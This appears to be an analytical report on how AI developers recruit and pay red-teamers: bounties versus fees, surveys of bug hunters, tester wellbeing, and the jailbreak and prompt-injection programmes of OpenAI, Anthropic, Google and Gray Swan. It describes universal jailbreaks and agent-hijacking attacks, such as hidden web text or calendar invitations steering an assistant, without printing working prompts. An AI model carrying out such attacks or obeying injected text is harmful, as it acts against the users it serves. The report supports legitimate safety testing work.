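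Bounties, prizes and fees perform about equally well when a flaw certainly exists. If there might be no flaw, a bounty attracts almost nobody, because each expert could be searching for something that isn't there. A developer with a well-defended model faces this problem, and a bounty that worked well on an earlier, weaker model could fail for this reason alone.

The developer could fix this by raising the bounty to about $138,000, which would attract the same 40 experts at an average cost of $60,000, the same as the fee. But the developer would need to be able to pay the full $138,000, and testers who dislike risk would want even more. A large company can usually bear that risk more easily than one person can, which is the main argument for paying at least part of the money as a fee.

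**The fee also gives the developer much better evidence that the flaw isn't there when a search finds nothing.** The estimated chance that the flaw exists falls from 50% to 11% if 40 paid experts find nothing, but only to 49% if one bounty hunter finds nothing. A developer offering a bounty might not even know that anyone had searched, whereas one paying a fee can ask for a record of the hours worked and the approaches tried.

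The case for bounties rests on effort and selection. People on a fixed fee may not try as hard. If 40 fee-paid experts had only a 2.5% chance each, they would find the flaw 64% of the time, less often than under the bounty when the flaw certainly exists. Hiring also requires the developer to recognise an expert. If effort didn't drop but half the people hired were really novices with a 0.2% chance each, the figure would be 66%. With a bounty, the developer can mostly rely on novices to screen themselves out. Paying a bonus for valid findings on top of a fee gives testers a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't solve the selection problem.

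With a fee, the developer can choose what each person covers, which helps make the searches varied. This advantage could matter more than the table suggests, because the calculation treats every search as independent, while forty people with the same training may all miss the same flaw.

Using retained testers alongside a public bounty can discourage people from taking part in the bounty. In the crowdsearch model, when a paid expert competes with a crowd for the same prize, fewer people in the crowd search. If the expert isn't good enough, the overall chance of success can fall. A developer could reduce this problem by barring retained testers from its public bounty or giving them different targets.

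### Which predictions have evidence behind them

The participation condition has the most support. It would explain why Google's higher rewards had the most effect on the most valuable flaws, if only experts have a realistic chance of finding those. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't know each tester's costs or chances of finding a flaw.

There is also evidence that duplicates increase as programmes become more crowded. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of a bounty platform that gained many testers during the COVID-19 pandemic, after which valid but duplicate reports rose disproportionately. The software programmes that Maillart's team studied had more findings when they had more testers. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the prediction that a bigger crowd might find less. Data from innovation contests support the argument about variety, because extra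 competitors improved results on highly uncertain problems even though they reduced individual effort.

The evidence that testers and attackers race to find the same flaws is weaker. According to Oyama and colleagues, research by RAND, an American policy institute, found that two parties discovered the same software flaw less than 1% of the time within 90 days and about 40% of the time over 14 years. If testers and attackers mostly find different flaws, paying testers more does less to stop attacks than the model by Gal-Or and colleagues implies.

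The proposals that would be most useful to an AI developer appear to be untested on language models. These include planted flaws, bonuses for variety, the best number of people to invite, and the choice between a bounty and a fee. A developer could test the choice between a bounty and a fee fairly easily by randomly assigning accepted applicants to a bounty, a fee or a mixture, giving them all the same target and number of weeks, and comparing the hours they worked and the different failures they found.

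## What testers say about joining, staying and leaving

Bug hunters say they join a programme for the money and a wide choice of targets, and leave because of slow replies and disputed decisions. Most of this evidence comes from people who look for ordinary software flaws. Studies of people who attack AI models are smaller and raise another problem, the effect of working for hours with disturbing material.

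In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what influenced them, had 159 people rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people about their answers.

### Who takes part and how they started

Bug hunters are mostly young men. Of the 159 people in the larger survey, 147 were men and 124 were under 30. By contrast, of the 115 who answered demographic questions from Ganguli and colleagues, out of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers in 2022, 60 were women and 84 were 35 or older, and nobody gave an age under 25. A developer can therefore reach quite different people through a bounty platform than through a general labour site.

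For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups who look for software flaws. Twelve came to it through a related interest, such as cheating at video games or exploring a school's network. Only one said money first attracted them. Most taught themselves outside working hours, and their confidence rose sharply when they found a good mentor. But mentors were hard to find for people who didn't already work in the field.

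Eight of the 16 interviewees described sexism directed at themselves or someone close to them, and three chose usernames that concealed their identity. A contest that requires real names on its leaderboard could deter people like them. Fulton and colleagues note that concentration makes the range of perspectives even narrower than the membership figures suggest. All the interviewees had joined the field, and people who tried and failed might describe worse obstacles.

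The people who test AI models have varied jobs. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is based on 28 interviews with people who deliberately got language models to produce forbidden output when formal testing teams barely existed. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 17 people in China. Of the 15 whose employers it gives, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing companies and two worked on government projects. The 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) include students. These samples are too small to show how common each background is, but people who test models for a salary or a degree have different reasons to stay than people who depend on bounties.

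### Why testers choose a programme and why they leave it

In their first survey, Akgul and colleagues asked separately about choosing and leaving a programme. Most of the counts in the table come from an earlier paper by the same team, *The Hackers' Viewpoint*, and the last column comes from the larger survey.

| Reason | Named for choosing, of 56 | Named for leaving, of 56 | Rank among 15 reasons for choosing |
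|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, meaning what testers may attack | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected reward | 36 | 5 | 2 |
| Legal protection | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Programme's reputation among testers | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| Chance to learn | 1 | Not named | 7 |
| Speed and quality of replies | 21 | 30 | Not rated |
| Disputed ratings or rewards | Not named | 26 | Not rated |
| Staff who are hard to work with | Not named | 23 | Not rated |

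Pay looks far more important for choosing a programme than for leaving it, but pay and disputes overlap as reasons for leaving. The 26 people who named disputes included some whose rewards had been cut because the company gave their findings a lower severity rating. A tester who expected $5,000 and received $500 may leave over both money and fairness.

For the larger survey, Akgul and colleagues converted people's ratings into a weight for each factor. The chance that a tester prefers factor A to factor B is then

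weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

The top two reasons, scope (weight 0.156) and expected reward (0.120), are close, and testers would prefer scope to reward about 57% of the time. They would prefer scope to the company's home country (0.006) about 96% of the time.

Scope matters because it affects how many flaws a tester can expect to find. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks is narrow in this sense. Testers ranked unclear scope as the third-worst difficulty of bounty work, after slow replies and disputed outcomes. A clear scope is harder for an AI developer to write if it must define how harmful an answer has to be to qualify.

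Testers also read price lists differently. Three interviewees who specialised in severe flaws looked for large top rewards, while three others looked at the small and medium rewards because they didn't expect to find anything severe. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that Google's higher rewards mainly increased the number of the most valuable reports. Seven interviewees said the price list was a poor guide to their likely earnings, which also depended on how many flaws they could find.

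Testers' stated reasons don't always match their behaviour. Programme age ranked 13th of the 15 reasons for choosing a programme, yet Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. Only five of the 56 people said they would leave because flaws were too hard to find, but the HackerOne records suggest that most testers stop after very few findings in any one programme. Some may not notice that they are running out of ideas, or may find it easier to blame the company.

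The surveys also mostly missed people who had given up bounty work altogether. For the larger one, Akgul and colleagues contacted 586 people with recently published reports. Most of the answers probably came from this group, so active, successful testers are likely overrepresented. People who left after one bad experience might complain more about how companies treated them, while those who never found anything might care more about difficulty.

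### Learning, recognition and legal protection

Money and learning were the two most important benefits of bounty work in the larger survey, with similar weights. Enjoyment came third. Reputation came ninth of ten, ahead only of non-cash rewards such as merchandise.

Eighteen of the 24 interviewees learned from other people's published reports, and ten used them to judge a company, for example by seeing how its staff had treated the person reporting. Confidentiality rules such as Anthropic's protect users but leave newcomers to AI testing with less to study. A developer could partly make up for this by sharing past reports with testers it has accepted.

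In an opinion article, *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, Telang and Hydari (2025) argue for mandatory disclosure standards, mainly because secrecy can delay repairs and leave users unaware of risks. Disclosure rules seem to matter less for keeping testers, since only two of the 56 people in the first survey named them as a reason to leave.

The low ranking of reputation fits poorly with the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, in which public credit can replace some of the cash. Most testers would probably not accept much less money in exchange for credit. But five interviewees said reputation brought invitations to private programmes, and nine said companies don't take reports seriously from people who lack it.

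A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules. Only four of the 56 people in the first survey named it, unprompted, as a reason for choosing a programme, but it ranked fifth when the larger survey listed it as an option. Sixteen interviewees said that bounties without this protection were risky, and six would not consider them. Fear of legal threats ranked near the bottom of the list of difficulties, perhaps because testers already avoid companies that might sue.

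AI testers deliberately send requests that a provider normally forbids, so they may also want the provider to promise not to close their accounts for authorised work.

### Slow replies and disputed decisions

HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* lists a first human reply within three business days as the basic standard that testers expect. A programme can meet that target and still seem slow. When Akgul and colleagues asked interviewees what a timely response meant, five talked about the time until payment, and others about the time until the first reply, the severity decision or the repair. Four interviewees said they could accept a late payment if the company kept them informed.

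Sixteen of the 24 interviewees remembered disagreeing with a company's decision on a report. Eight thought staff had misunderstood a report, and five suspected companies of trying to avoid payment. But nine said testers were sometimes at fault, for example by writing unclear reports.

These disputes can affect security as well as morale. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument over scope. Another said exploiting flaws became more attractive when companies frustrated them, which undermines one of the main reasons for running a bounty.

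A platform such as HackerOne can mediate disputes but generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Some of the eight thought platforms favoured the companies that paid them. Disputes may be more common in AI testing, where harm is a matter of degree. An appeal to outside experts, as in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, is one possible remedy.

### The cost of losing a leading tester

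These complaints matter more when a few people do most of the work. In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, a typical member of the top 50 contributed about as much as 60 of the other participants. Losing one tester could matter much more in a small programme. For example, if six regular testers produced 80% of the findings in equal shares, each would account for about 13% of the total.

Prolific testers also have more opportunities to become frustrated. Suppose 2% of reports lead to a serious dispute. Someone who submits five reports has about a 10% chance of at least one, while someone who submits 50 has about a 64% chance. Experienced testers may have fewer disputes per report because they know the rules and staff trust them, but their dispute rate would have to be far lower to offset the larger number of reports.

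**A programme could therefore lose much of its output after one disputed payment or slow reply, but this is an inference.** Akgul and colleagues recorded complaints and did not track testers' later findings. The loss would also be smaller than the tester's past share of the output if other people found the same flaws. A developer could measure the effect by comparing how often its regular testers submit another report after fast and slow payments, and after accepted and disputed ratings.

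### Irregular pay and the appeal of contracts

Few bug hunters in the larger survey earned enough to rely on bounties. Of the 115 who reported their annual bounty income, 90 earned less than about $30,000 and 12 earned at least $75,000. More than half of all respondents spent ten hours a week or less on bug hunting, so low earnings often reflect part-time effort.

Testers value the freedom to choose their hours, but nine interviewees said they couldn't be sure whether or when they would be paid. Four kept a full-time job elsewhere for stability, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting bugs full time. One believed they could earn more than $150,000 a year but would need savings to cover the gaps between payments. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens also draw on interviews with hackers and describe them as gig workers who bear much of the risk.

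In a 2026 survey by Cobalt, described in Help Net Security's *Bug bounties are broken, and the best security pros are moving on*, many security testers preferred contracts to open bounties. They liked the predictable income, the time for complex attacks and the direct contact with a client's engineers. Their complaints about bounties included late payment, disputed severity ratings and a race to submit simple findings. Testers who did both kinds of work said their most severe findings came mostly from contract work.

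Cobalt sells contract testing, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Most respondents already tested security for a living, and hobbyists who enjoy bounties might have answered differently. The published account also gives no sample size or percentages. The complaints are more convincing than the overall preference, because Akgul and colleagues, who weren't selling an alternative, heard similar ones.

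The most severe discoveries don't show that a tester becomes more effective under contract. Contract testers can ask clients for accounts and explanations that bounty hunters may not get, so a developer could improve its bounty program by giving proven testers similar access.

### The effects of disturbing material

People who test AI models for forbidden output may spend hours asking for descriptions of abuse or violence. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. The people who later reviewed the attacks could preview each harmful text and skip it. These reviewers also shared a chat group with the researchers, because specialists had recommended social support.

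After ten tasks, each reviewer received an optional survey about how often they felt various positive and negative emotions, with space for comments. Reviewers generally reported little negative emotion and more positive emotion. The workers who wrote the attacks also said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant distress.

This is encouraging, but reviewers who became upset and stopped before the tenth task would not have received the survey. Averages can also hide the effect on the 50 or so people who wrote most of the attacks and so had the most exposure.

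For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or attacked AI models, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did adversarial testing. Almost all the survey respondents were full-time employees or full-time contractors, so the survey provides little evidence about people who enter contests in their spare time.

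In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) use that research to argue that testers' mental health is a workplace safety issue. The testers whom Zhang and colleagues studied reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. The better they were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves. One content worker described the job as "scarring their brain for money". The sample was too small to show how common these effects are.

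Pendse and colleagues think testing a model may harm people in ways that moderation does not, because testers play the attacker and help create the material. They cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, which is closer to most chatbot testing, but the experiment did not have participants repeat the task over several weeks.

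Contract work can make it harder to get help. Many contractors lack health cover through the company whose model they test, and confidentiality agreements can discourage them from talking about the work. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other professions. Actors, for example, use routines to separate themselves from a role. Testers could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and discuss the experience with colleagues afterwards. A professional association could negotiate time for this and help contractors get health insurance.

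If the most skilled testers do feel worst, a programme could lose the people it depends on most. Prizes for the number of successful attacks would add to that risk by encouraging the top scorers to spend even longer with the material. A developer that pays testers for their time can limit their hours or vary their topics, though moving specialists away from their best subject may mean they find less.

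## How AI programmes recruit and pay testers in practice

AI developers offer their largest rewards for model failures to people already experienced in attacking models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks only through private programmes that testers must apply to join. OpenAI and Google also run public bounties for AI failures, but these pay less and exclude jailbreaks. Newcomers are more likely to learn the work in public contests such as those run by Gray Swan. Gray Swan's chief executive thinks the supply of capable testers has shrunk.

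### Current terms

OpenAI's security bounty covers flaws in its software, not the behaviour of its models in general. The table includes it to show how much more the company pays for finding software flaws than for finding problems in model behaviour.

| Programme | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Highest listed reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | $7,500 at launch | No agreement mentioned at launch |
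| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI products | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | $20,000 before bonuses | Testers may publish after reasonable notice |
| OpenAI, security | The public | Security flaws in software | $100,000 before bonuses | Standard terms of the Bugcrowd platform |

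Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) publish their own maximum rewards for universal jailbreaks. The $7,500 figure for OpenAI's safety bounty comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which summarises a news report. Google's $20,000 figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google's top reward was $30,000, so the $20,000 figure probably leaves out bonuses.

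OpenAI's maximum reward for a security flaw is about 13 times its maximum for a safety failure, before bonuses. Some findings could plausibly belong to either programme, such as a way to make ChatGPT reveal another person's messages. OpenAI's staff decide which programme handles each report, so testers may dispute the classification as well as the severity.

OpenAI also considers safety failures outside its list, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A tester can demonstrate the harm but usually can't tell from outside the company whether a discrete fix exists, so a tester who spends a week on an unlisted failure risks having the report rejected.

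Google sets each reward by the importance of the product and the kind of failure. A flaw in Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. Google pays the most for reports of AI systems taking harmful actions and of sensitive data leaking. It also pays for reports of attacks from one account on another, such as a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do something the recipient never asked for.

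Google's early payments were small. By December 2024, it had paid a little over $50,000 for generative AI reports, according to Brown and Jaycox. It had received more than 140 reports, so the average was roughly $360 per report. If Google paid only for the one in six that led to a fix, the average payment was about $2,100.

### Private programmes for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its 2024 trial and up to $25,000 in a short bounty on unreleased classifiers in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Its top reward is now $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000, as did its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026.

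OpenAI's maximum rewards for 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare because the tests differed. In 2025, testers had to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry with a single prompt. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten with several prompts. In April 2026, testers had to get answers to five biology questions with a single prompt, and could use only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

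If a prompt had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. The newer model may also have been harder to attack. A tester deciding whether $25,000 was a better offer in 2026 would have needed to know how much the number of questions mattered and how hard the newer model was to attack.

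Even the higher rewards look modest for the time these attacks can take. In a later round of attacks on Anthropic's defences, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. If a group spent that long on a universal jailbreak, a $35,000 reward would pay its members an average of about $20 an hour, and a $50,000 reward about $29. These figures are rough, since defences change and OpenAI's may be easier or harder to beat, but the work probably pays well only for people who are much faster than average.

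Both companies keep testers from one campaign to the next. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty with people from the 2024 trial, then moved the participants into a new programme for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI ran its biology bounty as separate campaigns until July 2026, when it became an ongoing programme with rolling applications. People who applied for the GPT-5.5 round don't have to reapply. Returning testers have less paperwork and can retry old attacks on each new model, but a group chosen mainly for its experience may keep trying the approaches it already knows.

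Anthropic said it kept the 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. That is a good reason, because slow replies drive testers away. A developer with three people to review reports may keep more good testers by admitting 50 and answering them within a day than by admitting 5,000.

Confidentiality terms are harder on testers. Anthropic's testers can't publish jailbreaks without permission, even ones the company has fixed, and they can't name one another. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, model answer, finding and message. Google, whose staff like to say "we buy bugs, not silence", asks for reasonable notice before publication.

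The stricter rules exist because a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and may always be, since jailbreaks are so hard to repair. But a tester who earns $35,000 from Anthropic can't show the work to the next company, and private programmes ask applicants to prove their experience. Anthropic could ease this problem at little risk by confirming a tester's record when another developer asks.

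### The criticism of safety bounties

The June 2026 post argues that current safety bounties are too narrow and unambitious. It cites OpenAI's public safety programme, which had rewarded only six reports. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum, so nobody was paid more than that in this period.

Six awards looks worse the longer the programme has been running. The post gives a start date of July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public launch on 25 March 2026, though the programme may have existed in some form before then. Six awards in the 11 months since July 2025 would be about one every two months, while six since the public launch would be two or three a month.

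Both rates are low compared with OpenAI's security bounty, which rewarded 209 reports between April 2023 and March 2025, or about nine a month, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. But software flaws are easier to define and confirm, and many more people know how to look for them.

The post offers three explanations for the low count. OpenAI's products may already be robust, which its author considers most likely. Too few people may know about the programme. Or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Nobody outside the company can tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why.

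Low rewards could also explain a small number of awards. A tester who gives up $1,500 in earnings to search needs a 20% chance of the $7,500 maximum to break even. A $250 payment covers three hours and 20 minutes of work at $75 an hour. Few experts would search for long on those terms, so a small number of awards is weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are hard to hijack.

The post also objects to OpenAI's rule that a hijacking must work at least half the time. An attacker who can reach 1,000 people with an attack that works 5% of the time would hijack about 50 agents. The post acknowledges that the programme's detailed rules are looser than the announcement. They allow less reliable attacks if the effect is serious, but the tester has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

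OpenAI could ask the tester for a log of, say, 200 attempts with ten successes, then rerun the attack automatically. This compromise would be cheaper than accepting every report. For an attack that works 5% of the time, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Running an agent 59 times costs much less than an afternoon of an analyst's time. Failures are harder to reproduce when they depend on something the tester can't control, such as an update to the model between the report and the check.

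Developers have better reasons for excluding jailbreaks than for the 50% rule. Jailbreaks are hard to fix and hard to tell apart. Google's staff also point out that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who used it, so it is hard to say which users were harmed. In 2023, OpenAI said that investigating such problems takes substantial specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

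The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weakest for dangerous knowledge, because someone who gets instructions for making a weapon can harm other people. The post says that OpenAI and Google should probably reward jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information. OpenAI already does this for biology, but it pays only accepted applicants and mainly for universal jailbreaks. A programme can pay for these jailbreaks without also paying for ones that only produce rude language.

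OpenAI has since changed some of the terms that the post criticised. In June its biology bounty offered $25,000, covered one model in one product and was due to last about three months. The programme now offers $50,000 and has no closing date, but it still requires applications and confidentiality agreements. The post also correctly says that Anthropic's May 2025 bounty was open for only about a week, but the people accepted could continue in the programme that replaced it.

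The post's most practical proposal is to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, listing the reward for each and leaving out dangerous details. A dozen real decisions would probably make the scope clearer to testers than a longer set of rules. Advertising the bounty inside the chatbot would also reach people who come across a failure, though it would bring in many complaints that aren't valid findings.

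The post also suggests using language models to grade submissions. That would make it cheaper to admit more people, but in Anthropic's 2024 trial, some testers earned money by exploiting the grading. A developer could use a model to sort reports and have a person check any that might earn a large reward.

### Open entry, private entry or both

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has proposed programmes specifically for attacks on safeguards, the techniques that stop an AI system from producing forbidden outputs or actions. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) describes the agency's two models, safeguard bypass bounty programmes and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. The agency asked researchers how open such programmes should be and which incentives would suit them.

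According to the agency, open programmes bring in more varied reports, while invitation-only programmes make risks easier to manage. It suggests that a hybrid might combine these advantages by letting anyone take part and giving trusted testers additional access. Software companies already do something similar. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a bug bounty programme split into public and private schemes.

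Parsons, chief operating officer of the bounty company Intigriti, distinguishes four degrees of openness in programmes. A public programme advertises its full terms to everyone. A registered programme shows them only to people with an account on the platform, and can require an identity check. An application programme publishes an outline and reveals the rest to those it accepts. An invitation-only programme is visible only to the people invited.

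The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are application programmes under this classification. A registered programme with identity checks might suit testing for many failures that are too sensitive to publish openly but don't involve weapons. Newcomers could start the same day, and the developer would still know who was sending the attacks.

Parsons also identifies the main difficulty with private entry, which is that many skilled testers learned their skills in public programmes. Such people are scarce, which favours inviting them directly. A developer that recruits only experienced testers saves on training, but if every developer does this, the supply eventually shrinks for all of them. No single company has much reason to pay for training that its competitors can use.

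Parsons recommends motivating testers with campaigns on higher-risk features, extra rewards for particular kinds of bypass and the worst outcomes, and prompt explanations of decisions. Intigriti sells the services that this advice would require. But Parsons also concedes that nobody yet has a benchmark for what these skills should cost, a useful admission given that Intigriti also advises clients on rewards.

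### From public contests to paid work

Gray Swan relaunched its contest site, the Arena, on 20 October 2026. The opening contest, on indirect prompt injection, had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. The prize fund was about 75% larger than the $171,800 the company awarded in its spring 2025 contest (Gray Swan, 2025).

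The leaders could earn a meaningful sum. If Gray Swan divided the whole fund in proportion to successes, and the top 50 had 88% of them, as in the contest with 464 participants, those 50 would average $5,280 each. For someone who worked full time for three weeks, that would be about $44 an hour, nearly three times the average in Anthropic's second jailbreak trial. If there were again about 400 other participants, they would average less than $100 each.

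Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots. Some Chinese open models failed within minutes, and skilled participants could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful tester was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules.

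The targets are now mostly agents. An attacker might have to hide text on a web page and work out how an agent will come across it during a task. Fredrikson says setting up such attacks takes much more technical knowledge. Models have also become more robust, so even people with that knowledge have to try for longer to succeed.

The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people and has not shrunk. Fredrikson said the number "definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people engaged. However, Gray Swan measures the community by participation in its channel on Discord, a chat service, and people can stay in a chat group for years after they stop attacking models. The 464 people in the earlier contest would be about 3% of that community.

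Fredrikson's account needs some caution because a company that recruits and trains testers benefits when its customers believe testers are scarce, though the account does fit the changes in the targets. A better measure would be how many people in each contest succeeded at least once against a current model, and how many of them had also done so in the previous contest.

The new Arena gives beginners a more gradual start, with easier challenges that stay open between major contests. It also offers certificates that participants can use to show what they have learned. Gray Swan had already offered weekly practice challenges covering chat, images, agents and reasoning. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even in a non-technical subject, could become fairly competent without years of experience.

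Gray Swan may invite top performers to work on its tests for clients. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have had their usual protections removed. A person could therefore start with a practice challenge, win a prize in a public contest and move into confidential work without ever having had a job in security.

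Contests help developers identify experts to hire for retained testing, because contest records are evidence of what people can do and confidentiality doesn't hide them. But rank is a crude measure, because it can reflect hours as much as skill. Developers hiring for skill should give more weight to successes against the hardest models and to attack ideas that nobody else had than to the total number of successes.

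Certificates could help people who can't spend hundreds of hours competing for a place on a leaderboard. Their value depends on whether employers trust them, and that trust will take time to build. A certificate for finishing beginner exercises is weak evidence that someone can find a new kind of attack.

### Paying testers to stay

OpenAI changed its security bounty in November 2026 to reward repeat participants. It had already raised the largest base award from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The new scheme raises the ordinary rewards and adds several bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

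OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base award of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000. OpenAI also multiplies the base award for high-quality reports, pays bonuses that rise across five loyalty tiers, and sets aside separate bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features.

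In one of OpenAI's examples of how the bonuses combine, reproduced in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* (2026), a tester in the top tier finds an exceptional flaw in a new feature and reports it well.

| Step | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base award for an exceptional flaw | | $100,000 |
| The feature is new | 1.30 | $130,000 |
| The report is of high quality | 1.15 | $149,500 |
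| The tester is in the top loyalty tier | 1.15 | $171,925 |

Punto Informatico reports the total and the multipliers for novelty and quality, which together imply the loyalty multiplier of 1.15. OpenAI calls the top tier 31337, an old hacker spelling of "elite".

In this example, the loyalty bonus adds $22,425 to the $149,500 that a newcomer would receive for the same flaw and an equally good report. On a $30,000 flaw in an older feature, it would add about $5,200 if the same multipliers apply. A top-tier tester considering a rival's programme would need to expect at least 15% more there to make up for the lost bonus, and would probably start at the bottom of any loyalty scheme the rival has.

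The 15% bonus is probably not enough to keep testers. The expected payoff falls by about 27% between a tester's fifth and tenth bounties in a programme, on the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to software bounties, so a 15% bonus would not make up for the fall even if it applied to every bounty. The 30% bonus for new features may do more to keep testers, because it also directs them to software that nobody has searched yet. A tester who has run out of ideas for ChatGPT's older features can start on the latest one without leaving the programme.

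A loyalty bonus also goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose eight of ten top-tier testers would have stayed without it, and the bonus keeps a ninth. If all nine find equally valuable flaws, OpenAI pays 15% more to the eight and 115% of the normal amount to the ninth. Counting the extra paid to the eight, the ninth tester's findings cost 2.35 times the normal price. That is still much less than under Google's increase, where each additional flaw cost seven to eight times the old average reward.

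The higher ordinary rewards look like a more expensive way to get more reports. At Google's overall elasticity of 0.21, quadrupling average pay would bring in about 63% more flaws and cost six and a half times as much. OpenAI might get a stronger response because its rewards started lower. Punto Informatico describes the old ones as rather low compared with those of competitors. Researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let people read private chats. Such a flaw could now qualify for a base award of up to $100,000.

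Report quality affects a tester's pay more at Google than at OpenAI. Google pays three times as much for the best report as for the worst, while OpenAI's example adds only 15% for quality. OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the flaw, see when an attacker could exploit it and measure the damage. If such a demonstration takes an extra day, the 15% would cover the tester's time on a $100,000 award, where it comes to $15,000, but not on a $2,000 award, where it comes to $300.

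OpenAI also pays the new rates for earlier reports that were still unpaid. It pays the difference between the old and new amounts for awards made in the 30 days before the announcement. This avoids punishing people who reported promptly, and it gives testers less reason to hold back a finding when they suspect rewards are about to rise.

Loyalty bonuses don't fix slow replies or disputed decisions, and they could make disputes worse, because a lower severity rating now reduces the bonuses as well as the base award. If the base award for a top-tier tester's good report on a new feature were cut from $30,000 to $10,000, the tester would lose about $34,000 in total, including lost bonuses.

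A similar scheme for model failures would need some changes. Loyalty tiers based on the number of valid findings would encourage people to submit many versions of one jailbreak, so a developer could count only findings that its staff judge to be substantially different. The bonus for new features would carry over more easily, because each new model is a fresh target and most developers would want experienced testers on it in the first week.

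### Testing bought by the hour

Developers also buy testers' time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection bought 1,000 hours of testing through Handshake and 500 through Mercor, two companies that recruit people for AI work, before releasing Beam. The testers covered 13 kinds of harm, including biological weapons, self-harm, copyright and privacy.

That averages about 115 hours for each kind of harm. Participants in Anthropic's first jailbreak trial spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a single set of ten questions. Reflection's testing could cover subjects that few bounty hunters would choose, such as verbatim copying of protected text, but 115 hours is little time to look for a rare failure in any of them.

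At $75 an hour, 1,500 hours would cost $112,500, more than a third of the prize money in Gray Swan's October contest. Anthropic's first trial got about three times as many hours for $95,000, because bounty hunters accepted a much lower average hourly rate. But Reflection could decide in advance how to use its hours, while Anthropic's participants decided when to stop.

OpenAI hires outside firms to help secure its own systems. Abdullahi reports that SpecterOps, a security company, continuously simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would work with its staff on a security sprint, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. Like the security bounty, this work concerns the security of OpenAI's systems, but it gives testers direct contact with the engineers who fix the flaws.

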